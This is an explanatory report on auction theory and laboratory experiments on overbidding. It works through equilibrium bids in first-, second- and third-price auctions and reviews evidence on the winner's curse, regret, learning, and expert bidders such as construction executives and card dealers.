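# Winner's curse and regret aversion in auction experiments

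## How should a bidder bid, and how is bidding studied in the laboratory?

An auction is a sale in which competing bids decide who gets an item and what they pay for it. Economists use auction theory, which is based on game theory, to work out how a bidder should bid under a given set of rules. Since about 1980 they have compared the results with the bids of people who play for real money in the laboratory, and they have found two puzzles. The first is that when an item has a single value that nobody knows for certain, the winner often pays more than it is worth. The second arises when every bidder knows exactly what the item is worth to them and the winner pays their own bid. Bidders can then avoid losing money, but they still bid more than the amount that would maximize their expected profit.

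### Private and common values

Auctions differ in their rules and in what the bidders know, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics. The main distinction in what bidders know is between private and common values.

With private values, each bidder knows what the item is worth to them. One person might value a picture at 60 dollars and another at 35, and neither would change their mind on hearing the other's figure. With a common value, the item is worth the same to every bidder, but each has only a noisy estimate of its value, which economists call a signal. The standard example is a lease to drill for oil in an unexplored area. The amount of oil is the same whoever wins, and each company hires its own experts to estimate it. Unlike the bidders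 for the picture, a company that saw a rival's test results would probably revise its own estimate.

Most real sales mix private and common values. Milgrom and Weber (1981), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, give the example of a painting, which has a purely private value only if the buyer does not care about an unknown resale price, the admiration of other bidders, or doubts over whether it is genuine. Experimenters still tend to use the pure cases because they pose different problems. Bidders in both cases have to think about what rivals will bid, but bidders for a common-value item also have to estimate its worth from incomplete evidence.

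### The rules of the auction

Four formats appear in the experiments.

- In a **first-price** auction, bidders submit sealed bids. The highest bidder wins and pays their own bid.
- In a **second-price** auction, the bids are again sealed and the highest bidder wins, but the price is the second-highest bid.
- In a **third-price** auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid. Nobody sells anything this way outside the laboratory.
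- In an **ascending clock** auction, a version of the familiar open-outcry or "English" auction, the price rises steadily and bidders drop out. The last one left wins at the price where the last rival gave up.

In a Dutch auction, which Dutch flower markets use, the price falls until a bidder stops the clock. Each bidder has to choose a stopping price in advance, and the highest one wins, so in theory it is the same game as a first-price auction.

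### The best bid in a first-price auction

In a first-price auction, a bidder who bids their full value makes no profit if they win. Bidding less raises the profit from winning but lowers the chance of winning. The best bid depends on how rivals bid, and they face the same trade-off.

The economist William Vickrey solved this in 1961. Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of bidding rules such that no bidder can gain by changing their own rule while the others keep theirs. He assumed that bidders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average money profit and not about how much it varies. In his simplest case there are N bidders, and each value is an independent draw from a uniform distribution, so that every value in the range is equally likely. The solution is that a bidder with value v bids

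v(N − 1)/N.

To check it, let values run from 0 to 100 and suppose that every rival follows this rule. A bid of b beats a rival whose value is below bN/(N − 1). The chance that one rival's value is that low is bN/(N − 1) divided by 100, and the chance that all N − 1 rivals have values that low is this number raised to the power N − 1. Expected profit is the gain from winning times the chance of winning:

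(v − b) × [bN / (100(N − 1))]^(N − 1).

Everything in the square brackets except b is a constant, so the bidder only needs to maximize (v − b) × b^(N − 1). Setting the derivative to zero gives (N − 1)(v − b) = b, and therefore b = v(N − 1)/N. A bidder whose rivals follow this rule does best by following it too, so the rule is an equilibrium. Vickrey showed that it is the only equilibrium in this case.

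With three bidders, a person with a value of 60 should bid 60 × 2/3 = 40. This bid wins when both rivals have values below 60, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and it then earns 20, so its average profit is 7.20. A bid of 50 would win more often (probability 0.56) but earn only 10, for an average of 5.63. A bid of 30 would earn 30 but win only about a fifth of the time, for an average of 6.08. With four bidders, the same person should bid 60 × 3/4 = 45, and the average profit falls to 3.24 because more competition raises the bid and lowers the chance of winning.

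Expected profit is fairly flat near its peak. With three bidders, someone who bids 45 when they should bid 40 gives up only 0.37 on average, so the incentive to get the bid exactly right is weak. The best bid with a value of 60 is also still 40 if all the rivals bid some other fixed fraction of their values, say 80 or 90 percent, because only the constant in the square brackets changes. This holds unless the fraction is so low that no rival would ever bid as much as 40. So a bidder who suspects that everyone else bids too high, in proportion to their values, has no reason to do the same.

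The formula also gives the strongest rival's expected value, assuming that the bidder's own value is the highest. The bidder makes this assumption because the bid makes no difference at equilibrium if a rival has a higher value. For example, if a bidder has a value of 60 and two rivals with values below 60, the higher of the rivals' values is 40 on average, which is the equilibrium bid. This is a simple case of contingent reasoning, which means working out what would be true if a certain event, such as winning, occurred.

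### Why other rules call for other bids

In a second-price auction, bidders don't need this calculation, because the best bid is their own value, whatever the others bid. A bidder with a value of 60, as before, might bid 60 or 70. If the highest rival bid is 55, either bid wins at a price of 55. If it is 75, both lose. The results differ only when the highest rival bid is between 60 and 70. If it is 65, for example, the bid of 70 wins an item worth 60 at a price of 65. Bidding below value doesn't lower the price, because the winner's own bid doesn't set it, but it can lose a profitable auction. A bidder who bids 50 when the highest rival bid is 55 misses a profit of 5.

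Economists call such a bid a dominant strategy. Vickrey thought this a considerable practical merit, because bidders can concentrate on what the item is worth to them without appraising their rivals. The same strategy is more obvious in an ascending clock auction, where the bidder should stay in until the price reaches 60. Milgrom and Weber point out that the two auctions are equivalent in this way only if bidders know their own values. When they don't, they can learn about the item's worth from the prices at which rivals drop out of an ascending auction, but they can't do this when bids are sealed.

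In this setting, the seller earns the same on average whether the winner pays the highest bid or the second-highest. With three bidders and values drawn uniformly from 0 to 100, the second-highest value averages 50, which is the expected price in a second-price auction. In a first-price auction, the highest value averages 75 and the bidder who holds it bids two-thirds of it, so the expected price is again 50. This is Vickrey's result, called revenue equivalence, which later theorists extended well beyond uniform values.

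The third-price auction is unusual because the equilibrium bid is above the bidder's value. Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, derived the formula for uniform values, v(N − 1)/(N − 2), and explained it as follows. Suppose a bidder with a value of 60 considers bidding 61. The extra 1 matters only if the highest rival bid falls between 60 and 61. The bidder then wins and pays the third-highest bid, which is very probably below 60. Raising the bid therefore remains profitable until the risk of paying more than 60 offsets the gain. With more bidders, the bids are closer together and the risk offsets the gain sooner, so equilibrium bids fall as N rises.

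| Format | The winner pays | Risk-neutral equilibrium bid | Value 60, N = 3 | Value 60, N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Own bid | v(N − 1)/N | 40 | 45 |
| Second-price | Second-highest bid | v | 60 | 60 |
| Third-price | Third-highest bid | v(N − 1)/(N − 2) | 120 | 90 |
| Ascending clock | Price at which the last rival leaves | Stay in up to v | 60 | 60 |

Kagel and Levin wanted the artificial third-price auction for that contrast. A person who always bids a little below their value looks like a competent strategist in a first-price auction, but a third-price auction would show that they were bidding out of habit.

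### How experimenters create a value

Outside the laboratory, researchers cannot observe what a painting is worth to a bidder, so they cannot tell from the price alone whether a high bid reflects a high value or a poor strategy. Experimenters solve this problem by setting the value themselves, a method called induced value. Vernon Smith set it out in *Experimental economics* (Smith, 1976), which starts from the premise that the decisions of suitably motivated people in a laboratory can help test theories of the wider economy. The motivation is money. The item on sale does not exist, but its buyer can claim a stated sum from the experimenter. Smith wrote elsewhere that without this right, a subject would have no more reason to buy than an investor would have to buy Chrysler shares that carried no claim on Chrysler's earnings.

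A subject whose screen or card shows a value of 60 and who wins at a price of 45 earns 15. The losers earn nothing. Vickrey had imagined a nearly identical parlor game in which each player draws a value from a deck of cards whose composition everyone knows, then bids without seeing the other players' cards. The highest bidder collects the difference between their value and their bid.

Experimenters can draw values for each round with a computer or a table of random numbers. In Kagel and Levin's experiment, values were uniform between $0 and $28.30, and subjects knew this and whether there were 5 or 10 bidders. In a first-price auction, the benchmark bid for someone with a value of $20 was $16 against four rivals and $18 against nine. At equilibrium the winner's profit would average $4.72 with 5 bidders and $2.57 with 10. Subjects started with $10 to cover losses and had to stop bidding if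 their balance fell below zero. They were paid their final balance in cash, plus a $4 participation fee. After every round they saw all the bids and the corresponding values, without names.

That design gives people many rounds in which to learn. Filiz and Ozbay (2006), in *Auctions with Anticipated Regret*, instead wanted a single auction, which would normally yield only one bid per person. They put subjects in groups of four, gave each subject a list of ten possible values between 0 and 100, and asked for a bid at every value. A random draw then picked the value that counted for money. Because any of the values could be picked, subjects had reason to bid seriously on all ten, and the experimenters got ten points on each subject's bidding rule.

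In common-value auctions, the experimenter draws one value for the item, keeps it secret, and gives each bidder a signal of it. The winner receives the true value minus the price, and so can lose money. The benchmark is harder to derive because the bid must also allow for what winning implies about the bidder's signal.

In either setting, overbidding means bidding above the risk-neutral equilibrium bid for that auction, whether or not the bidder loses money. For example, a bidder with a value of 60 who bids 50 against two rivals in a first-price auction is overbidding, even though she earns 10 if she wins. Researchers often report such bids as a bid/value ratio, which is the bid divided by the bidder's private value. In this example the ratio is 0.83, compared with an equilibrium benchmark of 0.67.

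A bid can differ from the benchmark without being a mistake. The first-price benchmark assumes that bidders are risk-neutral, care only about money and face rivals who play the equilibrium, so a risk-averse bidder may have good reason to bid higher. The second-price benchmark assumes much less, because bidding one's value in that format is best whatever the bidder's attitude to risk and whatever rivals do. Kagel and Levin therefore treat a second-price bid above value as a plain error.

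### Winner's curse, winner's regret and loser's regret

These three terms sound alike, and the difference between them matters for everything that follows.

The **winner's curse** arises in common-value auctions. Suppose an oil lease is worth 60 to any of three companies, whose experts give estimates of 50, 60 and 70 that are right on average. Each company bids 5 less than its estimate, so the third wins with a bid of 65 and loses 5. It ignored the fact that the highest bidder usually has the most optimistic estimate. As Kagel and Levin write in their encyclopedia entry *Winner's Curse*, "You win, you lose money, and you curse". They complain that many theorists instead use the term for the difference between an item's estimated value before and after taking account of winning, even when bidders allow fully for this difference and lose nothing. In this report, the term has its experimental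 meaning of systematic overpayment by bidders who fail to allow for the difference.

**Winner's regret** is regret at having bid more than was needed to beat the runner-up. In an example from Filiz and Ozbay, a bidder in a first-price auction values an object at $1,000, bids $900 and wins, then learns that the next bid was $50. She has made a profit of $100, so she has not suffered the winner's curse. But a bid of $51 would have won, and she may well regret paying $849 more than that.

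**Loser's regret** comes from bidding too little to win an auction that the bidder could have won at a profit. The same bidder bids $900 and loses to a bid of $901. She could have won the object for $902 and made a $98 profit. If the winning bid had been $1,050, she would have had nothing to regret, because she could only have beaten it at a loss.

This pair of regrets goes back to Engelbrecht-Wiggans (1987), *The Effect of Regret on Optimal Bidding in Auctions*, which proposed that they enter a bidder's utility alongside profit. The first regret came from the concern over "money left on the table" in federal sales of offshore oil leases. A winner can suffer both the winner's curse and this regret, but they are separate quantities. In the oil example, the company that paid 65 lost 5 because the lease was worth 60, and it left 10 on the table because the next bid was 55. If the next bid had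 been 64, the company would still have lost 5 but left only 1 on the table.

The winner's curse and regret also depend on different information. A cursed winner learns of the loss as soon as the item's value is known. To measure regret, a winner needs to know the second-highest bid, and a loser needs to know the winning bid. The experimenter decides whether to announce either bid, and can tell subjects before they bid whether it will be announced.

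## Do winning bidders overpay when nobody knows the item's value?

The idea that winning bidders overpay came from the oil industry. In 1971 three Atlantic Richfield engineers, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, published an article on sealed-bid sales of drilling rights. They claimed that oil companies had earned poor returns on offshore leases for years because winners bid too much. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Atlantic Richfield had once won everything it bid on in a sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years. The company wanted the three engineers to prevent a repeat.

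They argued that a lease tends to go to a company whose expert was too optimistic. In their view, the Gulf of Mexico had paid "something less than the local credit union" since 1950 (quoted in Richard Thaler's 1988 column *The Winner's Curse*). In a 1969 Alaska sale they examined, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. On 77 percent of the tracts, the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up. These gaps suggest that the companies' estimates differed widely. They don't show that anyone lost money, because a company that bid correctly could also have bid far more than the runner-up.

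Many economists doubted the claim because it implied that large companies with their own experts had kept making the same expensive mistake. Kagel (2003), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, mentions a simpler explanation for the claim from the theory of cartels. A company that persuades its rivals that everybody has been bidding too much can hope to pay less at the next sale.

Thaler compares two studies that disagree about whether companies lost money on the Gulf leases sold between 1954 and 1969. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen discounted future income at 12.5 percent a year and found an average loss of $192,128 per lease, with 62 percent of the leases dry. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau used a rate of 5 percent after inflation, changed other assumptions as well, and found that the companies made money. They also calculated that 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have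 earned more by scaling down all their bids. The median bidder should have bid 68 percent of what it did, though this was calculated in hindsight.

Hendricks and his coauthors did find average losses on tracts that attracted seven or more bidders, where the winner's curse should be worst. But most tracts attracted fewer than six. They preferred the explanation that companies may have allowed correctly for the number of rivals they expected and then faced more. Hendricks, Porter and Tan later found, in *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse* (2003), that bids on the same kind of lease were consistent with a common value. In their theory, fear of the curse can stop companies from bidding.

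### Jars of coins

Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, studied this question with 419 MBA students in 12 microeconomics classes at Boston University. Each class bid on four jars. One held 800 pennies, one held 160 nickels, one held 200 large paper clips redeemable for 4 cents each, and one held 400 small paper clips redeemable for 2 cents each. Every jar was worth $8.00, but the students didn't know this. The highest bidder received the value of the jar minus the bid, and had to cover any loss. Students also estimated each jar's value, with a $2 prize for the closest estimate, and gave a range that they were 90 percent sure contained the value.

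The mean estimate was $5.13, well below the true value, which should have protected the winners from overpaying. The mean winning bid was still $10.01, so winners lost an average of $2.01.

Bazerman and Samuelson told students that they were bidding in a group of a certain size, between 4 and 26, but did not divide the class into groups. Instead, they averaged the highest bids from every possible group of that size in the class. The result exceeded $8 in only 26 of the 48 auctions, and a handful of wildly inflated bids had a large effect on the average.

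Students with higher estimates bid more, but the number of rivals had no significant effect on individual bids. A student whose 90 percent range was a dollar wider bid only 3 cents less. But winning bids rose by about 18 cents with each additional bidder, and by $3.61 with each extra dollar in the average width of the ranges for a jar. A larger group is more likely to include somebody with a very high estimate, and the students didn't lower their bids to allow for this.

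The students had no practice and learned no results until all four auctions were over, so inexperience could explain their losses. Also, nobody could calculate how much a particular student should have bid, because nobody knew how accurate that student's guess was likely to be.

### Signals with a known error

Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, solved the second problem by controlling the estimates. In each first-price auction, the experimenters drew the value V at random from a range that the bidders knew. Each bidder's signal x was equally likely to be anywhere between V − ε and V + ε. The bidders knew ε but not V. After each auction, everyone saw V, all the bids and the signals behind them. Bidders started with some cash, usually about $10, and had to stop bidding if they lost it all.

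A signal is right on average, but the highest of several signals is not. N random draws from an interval divide it, on average, into N + 1 equal parts. The interval here has length 2ε, so the highest signal lies on average 2ε/(N + 1) below the top, V + ε. It therefore exceeds V by

ε − 2ε/(N + 1) = ε(N − 1)/(N + 1).

With ε = 12, the highest signal exceeds the item's value, V, by an average of 7.20 when there are four bidders and 9 when there are seven. For example, if V is 100 and there are four bidders, their signals average 92.80, 97.60, 102.40 and 107.20 from lowest to highest.

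When everybody follows the same bidding rule, the bidder with the highest signal wins. Bidders should therefore estimate the item's value assuming their own signal is the highest, which is another case of contingent reasoning. This estimate is x − ε(N − 1)/(N + 1). It is also the break-even bid, so if everybody bids more, the winner loses money on average.

To make a profit they have to bid less than that. Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, an earlier manuscript of Kagel's survey, give the risk-neutral equilibrium bid as

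x − ε + h, where h = [2ε/(N + 1)] × exp[−N(x − L − ε)/(2ε)]

and L is the lowest value the item can have. The formula holds for signals at least ε inside both ends of the range of values. The term h shrinks quickly as the signal moves away from the lower end. If L is 25, ε is 12 and there are four bidders, for example, a signal of 61 makes h about 9 cents. For most signals the equilibrium bid is therefore almost exactly x − ε. This is the lowest amount the item could be worth given the signal, so a bidder who bids it can't lose money.

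Suppose there are four bidders, ε is $12 and the three rivals all bid $12 below their signals. The fourth bidder gains nothing on average by adding 10 cents to a bid of x − $12. The extra 10 cents turns a loss into a win in about one auction in 240. The item is worth x − $6 on average in those auctions, so the bidder makes about $6 in each, or 2.5 cents per auction overall. But the bidder also pays 10 cents more in the quarter of auctions they would have won anyway. That costs 2.5 cents per auction overall, which offsets the gain, as it should at the best bid.

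| With ε = 12 | 4 bidders | 7 bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Average excess of the highest signal over V | 7.20 | 9.00 |
| Break-even bid | x − 7.20 | x − 9.00 |
| Equilibrium bid, ignoring h | x − 12 | x − 12 |
| Winner's average profit at equilibrium | 4.80 | 3.00 |

More rivals make it more likely that the winner's signal was much too high, which is a reason to bid less. They also leave less room to shade the bid for profit, which is a reason to bid more, as in a private-value auction. In this design the two effects cancel out except in h, so bids should hardly change with N and should, if anything, fall slightly. A bidder who treats the signal as a private value will instead bid more against more rivals. A discount that is profitable in a small group can also lose money in a larger one. If everyone bids 8 below their signal, the winner makes 0.80 on average against three rivals but loses 1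 on average against six.

### First-time bidders

People who are new to these auctions lose money. *First-Price Common Value Auctions* (Kagel, Levin and colleagues, 1989) reports 11 experiments with inexperienced bidders, who had two or three practice rounds before playing for cash. In the first nine paid auctions, the winner lost $2.57 on average, whereas equilibrium bidding would have earned $1.90 on the same draws.

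Winners lost money on average in 10 of the 11 experiments, and the losses were significant in seven. Only 17 percent of the auctions were profitable for the winner, and in two experiments none of the nine auctions were. In the worst experiment, winners lost an average of $6.57. By the end, 41 percent of subjects had gone bankrupt.

In these auctions, 59 percent of all bids and 82 percent of winning bids were above the break-even level. A few reckless bidders might have explained the results of the jar auctions, but they could not have produced these on their own. The remaining bidders later earned small profits, partly because the worst overbidders had gone bankrupt.

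### Larger groups

The 1986 experiment used people who had already taken part in at least one such series, and it varied the group size. Kagel's survey reproduces the main results.

| | 3–4 bidders | 6–7 bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's average profit | $4.32 | −$0.54 |
| Average profit at equilibrium | $7.48 | $4.82 |
| Winning bids above break-even | 19% | 54% |

Winners earned 58 percent of the equilibrium profit in the small groups and nothing in the large groups. Equilibrium profit also falls as groups get larger, but actual profit fell by more. In the three series in the table that have both small-group and large-group parts, average profit fell from $7.53 to −$2.92, from $5.83 to $1.89 and from $1.70 to −$2.74. The decline in the second series was about what equilibrium predicts, while the declines in the other two were more than three times the predicted size.

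Kagel and Levin's regressions on individual bids show that subjects bid more when they faced more rivals. Kagel calls this the hallmark of the winner's curse because it is the natural response of someone who considers only the added competition.

Kagel and Levin concluded that the curse had returned in the large groups. Cox, Dinkin and Smith (1999) objected, in a comment also called *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, that Kagel and Levin had not tested whether winning bids were significantly above the break-even level. Three kinds of test showed no general sign of a significant curse in groups of either size. Cox and colleagues acknowledged "some limited evidence" of a curse in the large groups but thought Kagel and Levin had greatly overstated it.

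The published table supports them on the losses. The average of −$0.54 is less than one standard error (about 60 cents) from zero, and no large-group series has a loss that is significant at the 5 percent level. But the average is many standard errors below the $4.82 that winners could have expected at equilibrium. Experienced bidders in large groups therefore clearly bid too high and gave up nearly all of their profit. It is uncertain whether they lost money on average, though first-time bidders clearly did.

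Later work also found that the number of bidders matters. EconPort, an online resource on experimental economics, describes an experiment in which competition determined how many people took part. The winner's curse was not a serious problem with three to eight experienced bidders, but it was still significant in markets with 12 potential bidders.

### Announcing one of the signals

Kagel and Levin also tested for the curse in a way that did not depend on whether winners made or lost money on average. In some auctions they announced the lowest signal to everyone before the bidding. In theory this should raise the price, but it can lower the price if bidders suffer from the winner's curse.

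In the example above, the four signals are 92.80, 97.60, 102.40 and 107.20, and V is 100. A careful bidder who holds 102.40 assumes that it is the highest signal, which implies a value of 95.20 and a lowest signal of about 88. When she hears that the lowest signal is 92.80, she raises her estimate to 97.60, halfway between that signal and her own. The bidder with 107.20 expected a lowest signal of 92.80, so on average he learns nothing new. But he knows that his rivals will now bid more, so he also raises his bid, and the seller gains.

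Now suppose the bidder whose signal is 107.20 thinks the item is worth that much. The announcement suggests that it is worth about 100, so he cuts his bid. Since he was going to win, the seller is likely to get less.

In groups of three or four bidders, the announcement raised the seller's revenue, but by only 38 percent of the predicted amount. In groups of six or seven, it reduced revenue by $1.79 per auction, although the model had predicted an increase of $1.78.

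Kagel and Levin's prediction was wrong. They had assumed that the bidder with the lowest signal would bid that signal and never win, but Cox and colleagues showed that this isn't an equilibrium. If everyone else follows the supposed equilibrium rule, that bidder can make money on average by bidding somewhat more. When there are two bidders, the one with the higher signal knows everything the other knows, so they can predict any fixed bid the other makes and will beat it only when that is profitable. The bidder with the lower signal therefore has to be unpredictable. Cox and colleagues concluded that Kagel and Levin's claims about the predicted and actual effects of public information did not follow from the theory.

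Kagel and Levin concede the error in their 2001 manuscript but add that the correct benchmark predicts an even larger rise in revenue. If so, the shortfall in the small groups was greater than they first reported. The $1.79 drop in the large groups doesn't depend on the benchmark, because it comes from comparing actual prices. Without the winner's curse, this drop is harder to explain than the average profits, since careful bidders would have had no reason to cut their bids.

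The same idea might explain an oddity in the oil leases. When a company has found oil on one tract, the neighboring tracts come up for sale as "drainage" leases, and that company knows more about them than its rivals do. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen found that the rivals earned a higher return on drainage leases than on unexplored tracts, even though nobody has an advantage in bidding for unexplored tracts. Kagel and Levin suggest that news of the discovery had reached everyone and corrected some of the overbidding. They acknowledge another possible explanation: a company buying an unexplored tract accepts a lower return because what it learns there may help it win the neighboring ones.

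### Were the bidders gambling with the experimenter's money?

Experimenters can't easily collect debts from students. Hansen and Lott (1991), in an earlier comment on *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, argued that this could explain the high bids even if bidders made no mistakes. Suppose a bid has an even chance of gaining or losing $10. It is worth nothing on average to someone who has to pay all losses, but it is worth $4 to someone close to bankruptcy who has only $2 left in their account and can lose no more than that.

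In their 1991 reply, which Kagel summarizes, Kagel and Levin examined their subjects' cash balances. They simulated auctions with four and seven bidders and an ε of $30, and found that a bidder with as little as $4.50 could not gain by departing from the equilibrium bid. Of their 50 bidders, 48 had at least that much throughout. They also argued that limited liability should have its strongest effect in small groups, where an aggressive bid is more likely to win, but the overbidding was worse in large groups.

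This is a good answer for the 1986 experiment, but it doesn't apply to the first-time bidders, because so many of them ran out of money. Better evidence on them comes from an experiment at the California Institute of Technology, reported in *The Winner's Curse* (Lind and Plott, 1991), which was designed to make subjects liable for their losses. In two sets of auctions, seven students bid as buyers under Kagel and Levin's rules with ε = $30. They also earned money in a second market run at the same time, and they agreed to work off any remaining debt at $10 an hour. Only one person had to, for about an hour.

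In three further sets, students were sellers instead of buyers. Each student owned an item of unknown value, and the one who asked the lowest price sold theirs. Everyone else kept their item and received its value in cash. A seller in this market can suffer the winner's curse by asking too little, but nobody can go bankrupt.

Winners lost money in four of the five sets. Buyers lost an average of $1.67 per auction in one of their two sets and $3.60 in the other, when equilibrium bidding would have earned them about $11 and $9. Lind and Plott concluded that Kagel and Levin's procedures did not cause the curse, and that it shrinks with experience but does not disappear.

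Their breakdown by period gives less support to the last point. In the first ten auctions the buyers lost an average of about $8 per auction, and the winners lost money in 16 of those 20 auctions. After that they made average profits of $4.57 and $3.12. Some winners still lost money, but that can happen to anyone who bids more than the safe minimum. Two of the three groups of sellers also moved from losses to profits. The third roughly broke even in its first ten auctions and lost money on average after that. In the last ten it lost 47 francs per auction, or only about 3 cents. So the experiment shows that people who must pay for their losses still overbid at first, but it is much weaker evidence that they keep doing so.

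A 1998 experiment by Cox, Dinkin and Smith, also in Kagel's survey, supports the same conclusion. Some bidders received a fresh balance before every auction, large enough that they could not go bankrupt. Across all the data, their bids did not differ significantly from those of bidders who could go bankrupt. After dropping sessions in which somebody had bid wildly while in debt, the experimenters found that experienced bidders bid higher with the safe balance, the opposite of what Hansen and Lott would expect. People with low balances may have bid cautiously to avoid being shut out of later auctions. But the experimenters also paid out on only some of the auctions with safe balances, so bidders may have taken those auctions less seriously.

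Lind and Plott also tested which rule best described their subjects' bids, comparing several that included the equilibrium bid and a naive rule of bidding the signal. None fitted the data well statistically, but equilibrium came closest and the naive rule was the worst. This left them puzzled about why people lost money if they were bidding roughly as the theory says.

With seven bidders and ε = $30, a bidder in equilibrium bids $30 below the signal and needs to bid $22.50 below it to break even. The buyers' estimated discount was about $23, with a standard error of about $3. The typical bid was therefore closer to equilibrium than to naive bidding, but it left no profit. The winner was often not typical, however. In 14 of the 37 buyer auctions, the winner did not have the highest signal and so must have taken a smaller discount than the bidder who did.

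### Recent evidence

In a new edition of his book *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler and the economist Alex Imas examine how well the anomalies from Thaler's old columns have held up. In an excerpt in Fortune (2025), they call the winner's curse one of the early laboratory findings that researchers also observed among experts making high-stakes professional decisions. The public radio station WMOT (2025) reports that, according to the book's updates, the evidence for each anomaly has strengthened since the original columns.

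*The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) compares an ordinary common-value auction with one in which the uncertainty concerns a probability instead of a value. The two are strategically equivalent, so in theory people should bid the same in both. In the common-value auction, subjects again tended to overbid, offering even more than the item's expected value given their signal, the amount a completely naive bidder would offer. In the probability version, they tended to bid less than the equilibrium amount, and the winners were less exposed to the curse. If people overbid only because they forget what winning implies, they should have overbid in both.

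## Do experience, expertise or other auction rules remove the winner's curse?

People who return for a second or third session of common-value auctions usually stop losing money. Experiments have found signs that some bidders learn to bid better, that others learn only a rule of thumb that works until conditions change, and that the worst bidders go bankrupt and don't come back, which improves the experienced group's results.

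### Learning and dropping out

Casari, Ham and Kagel (2006), in *Selection Bias, Demographic Effects and Ability Effects in Common Value Auction Experiments*, set out to separate the effect of learning from the effect of bidders dropping out. About 250 people, mostly Ohio State undergraduates, bid in groups of six under Kagel and Levin's signal design with ε = $15. In this design, a bidder has to bid $10.71 below the signal to break even, and the equilibrium bid is almost exactly $15 below it. In the first session, the average loss per auction was $2.47, and 37 percent of the bidders went bankrupt. A week later, the average was a profit of $0.75, compared with about $4.30 under equilibrium bidding.

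Only 61 percent of the bankrupt bidders came back for the second session, compared with 75 percent of all bidders, so the two averages describe different groups. The experimenters had prepared for this by varying the payments. Some bidders began with $15 instead of the usual $10 and could also win small lottery prizes. About 20 percent of them went bankrupt, compared with 46 percent under the usual conditions. In another treatment, bidders received a $20 fee and half of their first week's earnings only if they completed the second session, and 96 percent came back, compared with 60 percent under the usual conditions.

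When many people did not return, women outside economics and business seemed to increase their discount by $3.35 between the end of the first session and the start of the second. When nearly everyone returned, the increase was $1.29. A little over 60 percent of the apparent improvement therefore came from a change in who was bidding. For men, Casari and colleagues put the share as high as 75 percent or more. Standard statistical corrections for this kind of selection did not detect it in the same data, so earlier studies could easily have missed it.

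Susan Garvin and Kagel studied learning in these auctions in 1994, using experienced bidders recruited in the usual way. Casari and colleagues say that this study, like others, mixes the effects of learning and selection. If selection was as strong there, most of the gain between sessions did not come from learning.

Within a session, bankruptcy instead hides learning, because it removes the bidders with the most to learn. At the start, the typical woman bid only $3.90 below her signal and the typical man $11.20 below his. In the group with enough cash to survive early losses, women increased this discount by about $6.50 over 30 auctions and men by $1.60. The women's improvement was much smaller in the group where bankruptcies were common. By the second week there was no significant difference between the sexes. So individuals can learn a lot if they can afford the losses.

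Some bidders still did not learn enough. Men majoring in economics or business and the few students with below-median college entrance test scores discounted by less than $10.71 throughout the second session. Having heard of the winner's curse may not help either. One MBA student who arrived at an early session asking, "Is this the winner's curse experiment?" went bankrupt in the fifth auction.

### Rules of thumb

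In Kagel and Levin's 1986 experiment, people who had made good profits against three rivals bid higher when they faced six, although they should have bid slightly lower. Kagel concludes that they had learned to handle one situation without learning a theory they could apply to others.

Even the most practiced bidders, who have overcome the winner's curse, earn less than half of the equilibrium profit, according to *Super-Experienced Bidders In First-Price Common-Value Auctions* (Kagel and Richard, 2001). They use simple bidding rules made up of straight-line segments instead of the complicated equilibrium formula. They earn less because they bid too high within these rules. The simplicity of the rules isn't the cause, since a group using rules of this kind could in principle earn at least as much as at equilibrium. Their rivals' high bids don't justify their own, because the best response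 to rivals who discount their signals by less than ε is still to discount by ε.

### Construction executives

Students may be the wrong people to test. In *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*, Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989) recruited five construction executives with an average of more than 20 years in the industry. To make the task familiar, they had bidders compete to supply an item whose cost was unknown but the same for everyone, and the lowest bid won. The winner's curse here means bidding too low. With four bidders, ε = $12 and a cost estimate of $100, a bidder has to bid $107.20 to break even, and the equilibrium bid is about $112.

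| Four bidders | Executives | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's average profit | −$1.01 | −$0.37 |
| Average profit at equilibrium | $5.42 | $5.02 |
| Winning bids below break-even | 67% | 66% |
| All bids below break-even | 49% | 55% |

The executives did no better than economics majors from the University of Houston, and they showed little sign of improving over 24 auctions. Dyer and colleagues describe this as a strong and persistent winner's curse. Their statistics support a weaker claim, because neither the executives' average loss nor the average in any of the three student sessions was reliably different from zero. Still, both groups clearly earned far less than they could have.

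When two experienced students joined the executives to make groups of seven, the losses grew. The executives correctly raised their bids, but by too little. Announcing the highest cost estimate should have lowered the winning bid by $1.60, but it rose by $2.91. The students responded to public information in the same way, but the executives' result comes from only 11 auctions and is not significant at the usual level in a two-sided test.

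Dyer and colleagues think these people, who ran successful businesses, avoided the same losses at work by relying on rules of thumb that fitted their own market and had no counterpart in the laboratory. After hearing the instructions, one of them asked, "What is my overhead at this time?", although the experiment had no overhead. In the industry, overhead and other commitments differ between companies, so a low bid may mean that a company needs the work rather than that its estimate is too low. Contractors can also sometimes renegotiate a job that goes badly, though everyone the researchers interviewed knew of projects that had lost a lot of money.

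### Card dealers

In *Naturally Occurring Markets and Exogenous Laboratory Experiments*, Harrison and List (2007) compared dealers with ordinary visitors at a sports card show in Tucson, Arizona. Some took part in a laboratory auction under Kagel and Levin's rules. Each person made one bid that counted, after at least ten practice auctions.

In groups of four with similar information, the dealers bid below their signals by about 93 percent of ε, close to the equilibrium discount. The other visitors bid about 40 percent of ε below theirs, less than the 60 percent needed to break even. The dealers had probably never seen an auction for an imaginary item with a computer-generated signal, so what they had learned from trading cards carried over to it.

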